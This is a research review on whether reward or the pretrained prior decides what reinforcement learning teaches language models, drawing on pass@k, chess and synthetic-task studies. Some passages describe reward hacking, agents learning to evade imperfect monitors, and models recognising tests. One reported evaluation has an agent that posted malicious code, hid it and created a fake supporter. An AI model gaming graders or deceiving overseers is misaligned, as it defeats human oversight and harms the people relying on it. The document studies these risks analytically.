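In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) considers what an update does to the learner and disputes the common assumption that a learner trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, such an agent would choose the pleasure of pizza with no pizza over pizza with no pleasure.

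Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot earns a press, the processing behind its action is mostly about rubbish, such as recognising it, gripping it and carrying it. The update makes that kind of action more likely in similar situations. Later the robot learns that the button changes its own network. It still has no evident reason to seize the button, because it has never earned a press by thinking about the button, and so training has given it no tendency to pursue presses. It would be most likely to become a reward optimizer if it had already acted on thoughts of reward.

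Turner uses the word "chisels" for what reward does. The original essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but Turner withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general. A policy gradient changes the weights that would make the rewarded action more likely, which may not be the weights that did most to produce it. Turner still expects updates to come more easily along the lines of concepts the network already has. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals.

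Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing agents that pursue reward, as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the best policy, but in Turner's view they don't refute this, because they require the learner to keep trying everything. Rewards don't shape a learner that never encounters them, just as a person who never tries a drug does not become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been.

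Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best objection in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, because no practical reward matches the task perfectly. Gradient descent should then strengthen reward-seeking over time, like any other computation that increases reward. Lukas Finnveden added that the mismatch need not be large. If the model can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the human grader will like, training will keep pushing it towards that kind of thinking.

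Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a model for AI, took a middle position. In a learner's first examples, reward and task completion occur together, so the learner may come to like either or both, and it is hard to predict which. He would soften Turner's "won't" to "won't necessarily".

Turner also argued that an agent might protect its existing aims. If an agent wants raspberries and foresees that eating one very rewarding blueberry would make it want blueberries, it could decide not to eat the blueberry. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to foresee the update could also foresee the reward, and would eat the blueberry. They disagree about whether the agent plans according to its learned values or its predictions of reward, and either could be right depending on the agent's design.

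Christiano's objection has the same form as the hacking example, in which a higher-reward action that starts out rare overtakes honest work if training runs long enough and samples it often enough. The dispute therefore depends on how often a learner acts on thoughts of reward at the start, and how much extra reward it gets by doing so. Turner's robot starts at or near zero, but a language model starts higher because it has read about reward, graders and tests before its first rollout. Turner said in 2022 that the effect of pretraining on the argument was still to be analysed. If reward-seeking thoughts already occur in the starting model, Turner's own reasoning implies that training can build on them, so the prior remains important but is much less reassuring.

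### One output, several reasons

A program that passes its tests earns the same reward whether the model was trying to help the user, follow instructions or satisfy the tests. The model's written reasoning may reveal its aim, but that reasoning doesn't affect the reward if the checker runs only the finished program.

Turner's essay describes an agent that earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal, for reaching red things, and for anything else that always accompanies reward.

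The arithmetic of the update makes this worse than a simple failure to choose. Write z for the reason a policy acts on, x for the task and y for the output:

π(y | x) = Σ<sub>z</sub> π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

If two reasons lead to the same outputs on every training task, they have the same average reward. Like the equally good actions A and B, they are then subject to the ordinary policy gradient, which widens the lead of whichever was more likely at the start. A model that is initially twice as likely to act for one reason as for the other could finish training with that reason behind nearly everything it does. This is only a tendency in a real network, because the two reasons share weights, and the learning rule may also be biased toward one of them. The prior includes both the starting odds and any such bias.

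The objection that different reasons eventually produce different outputs is correct. When a red object appears that isn't the goal, the two agents can act differently and receive different rewards. But the toy model shows how slowly reward can make the wanted reason more likely. Suppose the reason the developer wants starts with a probability of 0.01 and a rival reason has the rest, and the two differ on one task in a hundred, where the wanted reason always succeeds and the rival always fails. The gap in average reward is then 0.01, and the wanted reason needs about 5,400 steps of size one to reach a probability of one half. If they differ on one task in a thousand, it needs about 54,000.

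Sampling makes this even harder. If the wanted reason has a starting probability of 0.01 and makes a difference to reward on one task in a hundred, only one early rollout in 10,000 both follows that reason and earns reward for doing so. A run the size of Minder's would contain about twelve such rollouts.

A developer can make reward distinguish between two reasons sooner by adding tasks on which they lead to different answers, provided the developer has thought of the rival reason and can check the answers. If no training task separates the reasons, no amount of training on those tasks will make reward favor one over the other. The argument that the prior decides is strongest in this case, which includes any difference that appears only out of distribution.

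### What the view predicts

If the prior decides the outcome of reinforcement learning, the same reward should affect different starting models differently, even when their scores are equal. Some evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A starting score is evidently a poor summary of the prior. The result would be less convincing if the weaker checkpoint caught up with longer training, because the prior would then have affected only the speed of learning.

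The view also predicts that the starting model, given enough attempts, can succeed wherever the trained model does. Pass@k studies test this prediction. It would be strong evidence against the view if a skill never appeared in a very large sample from the starting model but became reliable after training with reward on the same tasks. The evidence would be weaker if reward built up the skill through a series of easier tasks, because the starting model might already have had all the component skills.

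Ord predicts that reinforcement learning will improve the abilities that developers train and produce fewer unplanned ones than pretraining did. Large gains on subjects far from the training tasks would be evidence against this, unless the starting model already had the relevant skills but used them badly.

If the prior decides a model's motives, two models that behave alike in training for different reasons should keep those reasons as long as both lead to the same behavior on the training tasks. Researchers can test this by giving models different motives before reinforcement learning and checking whether those motives remain afterwards. If long training on the same reward gave such models the same motive, the case for the prior would lose its most important claim. The evidence against it would be strongest if that motive were reward itself and the models had shown no sign of it before.

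## The case that reward decides

AlphaZero became superhuman at three board games without any human games to imitate. People who think reward decides the outcome take this as proof that reward, combined with search, can create skill that was not already in any data. They expect more general learners to gain skill the same way, and some expect reward to determine those learners' goals as well as their abilities.

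### What AlphaZero proves

Steven Byrnes's *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) presents a thought experiment in which a program like AlphaZero is trained on the board game Reversi. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it gets better and better at winning. With the two numbers swapped, it gets better at losing, until it is superhuman at Anti-Reversi, a different game. The random starting weights, network, rules and search are the same in both runs, so the reward accounts for the whole difference. Mao and colleagues instead gave two OLMo checkpoints the same rewards and got very different gains. Each comparison shows that one factor can matter a great deal, but neither shows which of the two matters more.

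AlphaZero relied on much more than reward. Its network was suited to the board, and it had the rules of the game, so its search could work out the exact position any move would lead to without playing it. The search then gave the network a target at every move, rather than one result per game.

Self-play also kept the results informative. Two equal players each win about half the time, so if we ignore draws, each result carries close to one bit of information, however strong the players become. Few real tasks have all of these advantages. If a policy completes a task once in a thousand attempts, each attempt yields only about 0.01 bits on average. Attempts can also be slow, and a single attempt at building a company takes years.

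David Silver, one of AlphaZero's developers, and Richard Sutton, another pioneer of reinforcement learning, think the wider world offers plenty of rewards. Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) quotes a book chapter in which they list profit, exam results, energy use and dozens of other signals that could serve as rewards. They suggest that even one such signal might produce broad intelligence, since achieving a simple goal in a complicated world can take many different skills. This answers the worry that real tasks lack rewards, but it doesn't make the rewards any easier to obtain, and a year's profit still takes a year to arrive.

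A learner could avoid some of the wait if it received reward for its thoughts. In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, Byrnes describes someone who realizes an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment, and feels the reward at that moment. Most reward functions in AI research don't work this way, so the example shows only that such reward is possible.

### Why reward might take over from imitation

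In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes accepts most of the case for the prior as a description of 2025's language models, and attributes 99% of their competence to imitation of what people would write. The estimate rests partly on a count of bits like the one for the ten-token answer, in which pretraining accounted for 94% of the bits.

But Byrnes expects imitation to stop being enough. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes sees only two workable ways for any system to find the very unlikely sequences of actions that build a company or a new science. The system can copy people who already know how, or it can have preferences about the future and search for actions that satisfy them.

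Byrnes then imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humanity, in a similar position, invented language, science and industry with no outside data. The models would have to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would pile up, so Byrnes concludes that they would have to choose based on consequences. Over the centuries, this selection would leave almost nothing of pretraining's influence. Developers who want that kind of inventiveness will therefore either change language models until they plan for consequences or replace them with something that does.

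The arithmetic of the KL penalty shows when dilution works. Suppose developers replace the reference model after each period of training, as DeepSeek did, and each period reaches its optimum. After *n* periods, the log-odds of one behaviour against another are

log(starting odds) + *n*·Δr/β

where Δr is the difference between their average rewards. The prior's term stays fixed while the reward's term grows. In the hacking example, overturning starting odds of 1 to 1,000 took four periods, and odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would take only seven. But if Δr is zero, the starting odds survive any amount of training.

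A commenter on Byrnes's 2026 post objected that a good enough imitator of people would also imitate how people invent things, and could then go beyond its data without becoming ruthless. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the process that takes Joe from one to the other when the subject is new. Byrnes supports this claim about how far imitation generalises with reasoning rather than an experiment.

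Byrnes also notes that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while AI developers needed fifteen years and $5 billion. Commenters reasonably replied that the person starts with an evolved visual system and years of everyday experience, and that engineers have spent a century redesigning roads and cars around human drivers. So the person in Byrnes's example owes much of their learning speed to what they had before the first lesson.

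### From reward to motive

A language model picks up human motives along with human abilities, because the text it imitates reflects both. An agent that learns only from reward has no such source. In Byrnes's example, someone who watches Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but that gives them no reason to join unless they already like ice cream. People often feel some pull to join anyway, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives in the brain's reward function.

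Byrnes considers agents that rate each plan with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward the plan will bring. Training moves this estimate towards the actual reward, so the agents learn to favour plans that lead to whatever the reward function rewards.

A reward function can respond only to what it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that earn reward for a mission and lose it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose breaking a rule adds 0.2 to the average reward, and a monitor catches one violation in ten and deducts 1 for each one it catches. Breaking the rule then gains 0.1 on average. This is a reply to the argument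 that reward cannot select between motives that produce the same behaviour. An agent that fears detection would earn the same reward as an honest agent under a perfect detector, but it can earn more under an imperfect one.

Reward can teach an unwanted aim without any human text. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that prioritized reward over other measures of success. In the racing game Coast Runners, its boat went in circles while on fire, scoring points instead of following the course.

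Silver and Sutton propose to prevent such failures with a reward function that adapts to each user. Someone who wants to get fitter might set the agent to improve their heart rate, sleep and step count. Byrnes points out that the agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. User feedback could correct that trick, but Byrnes thinks every reward function the proposal allows would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, so adapting the choice to the user would not help.

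Byrnes therefore calls for a new field. Byrnes says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of 2024, Byrnes predicts that developers of brain-like AI will find a slot in their code for the reward function and not know what to put there. Byrnes looks for an answer in the brain's "Steering Subsystem", the mostly innate parts that supply reward, because human rewards sometimes produce compassion.

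An agent's aims still depend on what it encountered during training as well as on its reward function, so its motives need not copy that function. Byrnes is close to Turner on this point. People share most of their innate rewards but grow up wanting very different things. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they would find highly rewarding because their value function already rates addiction as bad, and some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's reward.

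Language models complicate the argument further because they have concepts of honesty and of what a user wants before their first reward, whereas AlphaZero began with no concepts. Another objection in the comments on Byrnes's 2026 post is that reinforcement learning could turn such a model into a capable planner with roughly human goals. Byrnes would expect those goals to fade with enough training. The log-odds formula also predicts this if other goals earn more reward and the model sometimes acts on them.

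### Weak and strong reinforcement learning

It is unclear how much training is enough for reward to override the prior. The forum essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a hypothetical model that has learned to predict three people: Larry, who is rude and impulsive, Bob, who is polite and careful, and Alice, who is clever, helpful and honest. Fine-tuning on good examples makes the model write more like Bob and Alice, though it can still write like Larry. Weak reinforcement learning may do much the same, using a score instead of examples. Strong reinforcement learning, according to the essay, favours whatever behaviour earns reward, even if it resembles nobody in the pretraining text.

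The essay's main evidence is that under enough pressure from reward, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer. If training only chose between Larry, Bob and Alice, the reasoning should still look human. The essay gives no data for this, and the inference is shaky. A person can start taking notes in private shorthand without changing character. Similarly, when a checker grades only the final answer, the reward does nothing to keep the model's reasoning legible, so its style could drift while the model kept the aims it got from pretraining.

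*Foom & Doom 2* gives a similar account, but of motives rather than characters. Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Lasting niceness is far more common than the treacherous kind because it is more common in human writing. Preference training removes most of the grumpy and incoherent behaviour but does not favour either kind of niceness over the other, so the ratio between them stays the same. Training on verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, which Byrnes thinks makes treachery relatively more common.

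The optimum under a KL penalty would leave the proportions unchanged. Without a penalty, the three-action model is more encouraging than Byrnes's picture, because the more common kind of niceness would grow relative to the less common kind. Byrnes's evidence for the later shift towards treachery comes partly from users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Byrnes also notes that some early training tasks had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and developers can fix those.

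Nobody has measured where strong reinforcement learning begins. Compute is a poor measure because much of it goes into generating rollouts rather than changing weights. A better measure might be how probable the trained model's rollouts are under the starting model. If the starting model would occasionally produce them, training has probably done little more than select among behaviors it already had. But thousands of small changes in wording can also make a long rollout very improbable, so researchers would need to determine which changes matter.

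Reward may decide a great deal even if it only selects among existing behaviours. One commenter on Byrnes's call for a new field argues that pretraining supplies the potential behaviours, that reward selects which ones users get, and that this selection is most of the work of alignment.

### Christiano's warning

In 2022, Paul Christiano argued against Turner that training would strengthen reward-seeking. Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback at OpenAI, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened the first lecture by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

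*Sock puppets* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton believe training on human ratings rewards models for scoring well rather than for being helpful, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also said models can recognise a test and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for.

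The incident doesn't clearly separate the effect of reward from that of the prior. People have long used fake supporters online, and a model could have learned the tactic from text about them. Reward may have taught the agent to keep going until it met the challenge, while pretraining supplied the method.

Cheating may also be declining. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If better graders caused the drop, it supports the view that reward decides, because behaviour changed when developers changed the reward. If the models have instead become better at spotting tests, the drop is little evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Patel (2026), introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*, says fixing reward hacks and building better graders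 will help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### What the view predicts

If reward decides how a model ends up behaving, changing the reward should affect its behaviour more than changing its pretraining does, and the gap should grow as training continues. Researchers could test this by taking two models with different pretraining and training each on two rewards that favour different behaviour. They could then check whether the four resulting models are more alike when they share a reward or when they share pretraining. If models that share pretraining were still more alike after very long training, that would be strong evidence against this view.

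The view also predicts that long training will produce reliable success on problems that the starting model cannot solve in any practical number of attempts, as self-play did for AlphaZero.

Byrnes's argument about motives predicts that training against an imperfect monitor will reduce the violations it catches more than those it misses. Developers could test this with a second monitor that looks for different signs of the same violations and never affects the reward. If the second monitor's count fell as fast as the first's over a long run, the model would probably have learned the rule itself, and the claim that agents learn only to avoid getting caught would look wrong for language models at that scale of training.

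## Whether reward can teach what the starting model almost never does

Researchers who emphasise the prior and those who emphasise reward disagree about whether training can make a model reliable at problems the starting model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. Researchers have tested this on mathematics, code, physics and chess, nearly always with small models. The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because before training, the behaviour that later became reliable appeared once in four attempts in some experiments and once in twenty thousand in others.

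### Convergence on one format

Outsiders rarely know what data a released model was pretrained on. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open collections of mathematical text and three sets of worked problems. Two of the sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, give solutions as code, while OpenMathInstruct2 gives them in English. Each set formats its solutions differently, so a program can recognise which set an answer resembles.

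The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a right answer. A small model previously trained on all three sets switched to writing almost only TinyGSM-style code before finishing its first pass through the problems, and most of its gain in accuracy came during that switch. By the end, the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts had fallen slightly. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in English and that share held steady, while accuracy on single attempts ended up about the same as with the weaker penalty.

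This resembles the growing lead of action A over action B, but the format that was more common at the start did not always win. One model was pretrained on one pass through TinyGSM and four through OpenMathInstruct1. Initially, 62% of its answers were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in TinyGSM's, yet reinforcement learning settled on TinyGSM, usually the more accurate format for models of this size. This also fits the toy model, in which an action that earns more reward can overtake a more common one. But when another model was pretrained on eight passes through OpenMathInstruct1, reinforcement learning settled on that format and the finished model was worse, although the starting mixture was similar and TinyGSM answers were again more accurate. Starting frequencies and success rates therefore don't fully predict where training ends up.

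In every case, the format that became dominant came from pretraining. This is good evidence that reward selects among existing styles, but weaker evidence about whether it can teach new abilities, because a reward based only on the final answer creates no incentive for a new format.

### Giving the starting model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for amplification in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models trained by reinforcement learning on maths, code and image problems with their starting models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion weights led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one of the group's own training runs, accuracy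 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the starting model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and the trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Average accuracy has risen from 5% to 45%. But given 128 attempts at each problem, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

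Pass@k can fall even if a model learns to solve some new problems, as long as it loses more than it gains. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, separate the verified solutions that training keeps, adds and loses. They conclude that current methods can make some of a model's existing successes more reliable while causing it to lose access to others. Yue and colleagues found that on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the starting model solved.

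They tried several ways to remove the effect. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped slightly, as did sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, which makes its answers more random. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because Zhao and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty protected variety.

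A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts tested. A network of that size can evidently learn to solve more problems, so its size does not explain why training with reward had not expanded the range of problems it could solve.

### A few decisions in a long answer

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the starting model was likely to produce the trained model's answers. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability, on average, to each token of a text. On two AIME problems, the starting model's perplexity was about as low for the trained model's answers as for the more typical of its own answers.

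However, averaging can hide a rare choice. In an answer of 6,500 tokens, one choice that the starting model would make once in a thousand tries raises perplexity by only about 0.1%. If success depends on a few such choices, this test would miss them.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few token choices account for most of the gain. Their starting model, with 4 billion weights, solved 10.0% of AIME problems per attempt, and its trained version solved 19.3%. They then generated answers with the starting model, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the starting model's score to 18.4%, nine tenths of the way to the trained model's. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score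 to 13.2% alone.

The gain from the opening word was easy to reach. The later choices were worth more, but it is less clear how likely the starting model was to make them in the right sequence. If ten decisions each have a one-in-ten chance, all ten would occur together once in ten billion attempts, even though none of them is unusual. A small number of changed tokens is therefore compatible with either view.

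With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The gain in accuracy evidently did not require losing all the variety that training removed. The comparison slightly favors the combination because it ran both models at every step.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that reward mainly strengthened internal features associated with formatting, such as step breaks and the marks around a final answer. Under a grader that required the right format, adding those features to the starting model by hand raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Scores changed much less under a grader that did not check format.

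The researchers also collected 29 GSM8K problems that another small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the test before training had used a single answer, built from the most probable token at each step. When the researchers sampled answers instead, the starting model was right 23.5% of the time on average. It solved most of these problems fairly often, so the result is little evidence about behaviour that almost never occurs.

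Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under the grader that ignores formatting. Du and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in reasoning, which came more slowly than the gain in formatting.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score better because it stops sooner. Evaluators limit the length of an answer, and one that runs past the limit scores zero even if the reasoning is good. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divided the gains of 20 released models into three parts. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion weights, and all were trained from models that already wrote out long reasoning. The first part of the gain came from finishing in time. The second, which Yang calls reliability, came from being right more often after finishing. The third, reach, counts the problems that the trained model solved but the starting model got wrong in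 all eight attempts despite finishing each one, minus the problems where the reverse happened.

Under tight limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough room to finish, most of the gain came from improved reliability. Reach never exceeded 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems.

Subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved matters, because a model can easily fail all eight attempts at a problem it sometimes solves. In fact, the starting models had slightly more of these problems than the trained models did. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. For the great majority, the difference disappeared when the starting model got more attempts or when Yang generated the answers again. For others, the answers differed only in how they were written. That left five problems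 that only a trained model solved.

Five is small but not zero, and these starting models had already learned from the reasoning of stronger ones. They therefore had less left to learn during training than a model that had only been pretrained.

### Why pass@k cannot settle the matter

The most obvious concern is that a model may reach correct answers by lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems that the models solved. The starting model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for five of six on the AIME, excluding one unclear case, so luck explains few of these successes. Lucky guesses are even less of a concern in their coding results,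 because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 28% of the time. No finite number of failures can show that a solution has probability zero, and a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives practically every text some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would contain the right reasoning given an astronomical number of attempts.

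The question is therefore what the model can reach in practice, which depends on how it is sampled. A researcher who makes 1,024 attempts at one problem may find a solution that a training run with sixteen attempts at it would probably miss. But a training run may make millions of attempts on related problems over its whole length, and success on one can raise the chance of success on another. Pass@k measures neither the number of attempts made in training nor this transfer between problems.

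Pass@128 also has a ceiling, so if the starting model already solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts, training can barely raise it, however much the model learns.

### Longer training and wider sampling

ProRL uses prolonged reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. Its supporters regard it as evidence that training can expand the range of problems a model solves if it lasts long enough. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) places ProRL in a two-stage account, in which early training exploits what already works and may narrow the model's abilities, while later training explores and can widen them.

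ProRL reached a plateau after about 3,000 steps, and its maths results then declined. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, restarted improvement from that plateau by raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512. In their explanation, when the sampled rewards are positive on balance, an update can take probability away from every answer outside the sample, including correct ones. For an answer with probability *p*, the expected size of this effect is proportional to *p*²(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where *N* is the number of rollouts. If *p* is 0.01, the factor (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> is 0.85 with 16 rollouts and less than 0.01 with 512.

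In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens among 128,000, small groups of rollouts left some correct tokens less likely than before, while very large groups made all of them more likely. The mathematics covers one update to one token, so it is only a rough guide to a long answer. But the experiment shows that training that plateaus with sixteen rollouts has not necessarily reached the limit of what reward can teach.

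ProRL doesn't show how much of the later gain was new ability. Yang tested ProRL's second version on physics problems under the limit it was trained with, about 8,000 tokens, and found that its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. Physics was not ProRL's main subject, so its gains on other subjects may have come from something else.

### Problems just out of reach

The clearest gains beyond the starting model appear on tasks designed to test for them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed between two and ten arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths, and counted an answer as right only if every step was correct, to exclude lucky guesses.

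On problems of two to ten operations, training raised accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128, which was already near its ceiling. Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern. Training on problems of eleven to fourteen operations, which the starting model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both on those problems and on problems of fifteen to twenty operations. When the training problems were much too hard, the gains disappeared.

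Rewarded practice on slightly easier problems taught the models to find solutions that the starting model could not find in 128 attempts. The individual operations all came from pretraining, and the models learned to carry out longer chains of them.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular story setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Any pretraining problems in that setting had only two operations, but reinforcement learning included problems in it with up to twenty. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to the setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but succeeded at 1%, even on the longest problems.

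One per cent of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, which is a substantial amount. It is unclear whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and for a model pretrained on ten trillion tokens, 100 million would be only 0.001%. The experiment is much stronger evidence that a threshold exists than that any particular percentage applies to larger models.

### What chess models gain from pretraining

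In chess, researchers can follow a model's individual decisions, because they can measure the probability it gives each legal move, and a puzzle has one best move at each turn. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then trained them on puzzles, rewarding them only if every move was right. Unlike AlphaZero, these models first learned by imitation and had no separate search program.

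Models that better predicted human games before any reward also tended to rank higher after reinforcement learning. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.93 to 0.99 with more reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining data also tended to improve faster, and the gap between stronger and weaker models tended to widen over the range tested, which suggests that the prior gave more than a head start. For the smallest model analysed in this way, runs had levelled off enough to estimate a ceiling, which also depended on pretraining. A similar pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion weights trained on mathematics.

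This is some of the best evidence that the prior matters, but reward still matters too. As the total training budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the best share to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32%.

On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already favoured, but on hard ones it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three. A move just below that threshold would still turn up in about half of all groups of sixteen attempts. But a puzzle that needs three such moves in a row would be solved only about once in 8,000 attempts, so improving single moves can produce solutions that the starting model almost never found.

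Training on hard puzzles also strengthened wrong moves that the model already preferred. These gains and losses partly cancelled out, and for the larger models pass@16 stayed nearly flat while single-attempt accuracy rose.

### Starting from an early checkpoint

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how little pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. They saved copies of a 1-billion-parameter model throughout a 50-billion-token pretraining run and applied reinforcement learning to each. Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of the 4-billion-token copy from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

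On checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs never improved even though they differed from successful runs only in their random seed, and the headline figures exclude these failures. One would expect such failures if learning depends on an early lucky success. The pretraining text was also 20% high-quality mathematics, so the model learned more arithmetic from 4 billion tokens of it than it would have from the same amount of ordinary web text.

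Reinforcement learning directly from a checkpoint raised both pass@32 and accuracy on single attempts. When the model was fine-tuned first, fine-tuning raised pass@32 and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing others attribute to reward comes from the fine-tuning before it.

Their evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Yue and colleagues tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and found that the range of problems the models could solve narrowed at larger numbers of attempts, often in the hundreds. A model can solve more problems than before at 32 attempts but fewer at 256. The two routes also reached similar pass@32 scores on GSM8K from 10 billion tokens onwards. Fine-tuning had already produced the gain in coverage before reinforcement learning began, so whether reward appears to widen or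 narrow a model's abilities depends partly on where the measurement begins.

On harder problems, adding well-chosen pretraining text increased the gains from reinforcement learning more than using a larger model did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining substantially increased those gains on competition problems. A model four times as large scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but its scores rose no more than the smaller model's.

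### Knowing the parts without combining them

A model may be able to perform each step of a solution and still never produce the full solution. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, modulo 10. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

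Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. The table shows how many unseen problems each version solved within 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and its single-attempt accuracy afterwards.

| Fine-tuning before the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
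| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 3% → 17% | 2% → 23% | 9% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 18% → 45% | 63% → 98% | 7% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 89% → 99% | 99% → 99% | 53% → 87% |

In the third row, all three models performed F and G almost perfectly when asked to do one at a time. None produced a correct sequence in 9,600 attempts at the unseen problems, and reinforcement learning made no difference for two of them. A hundred examples of mixed sequences were enough for reinforcement learning to work.

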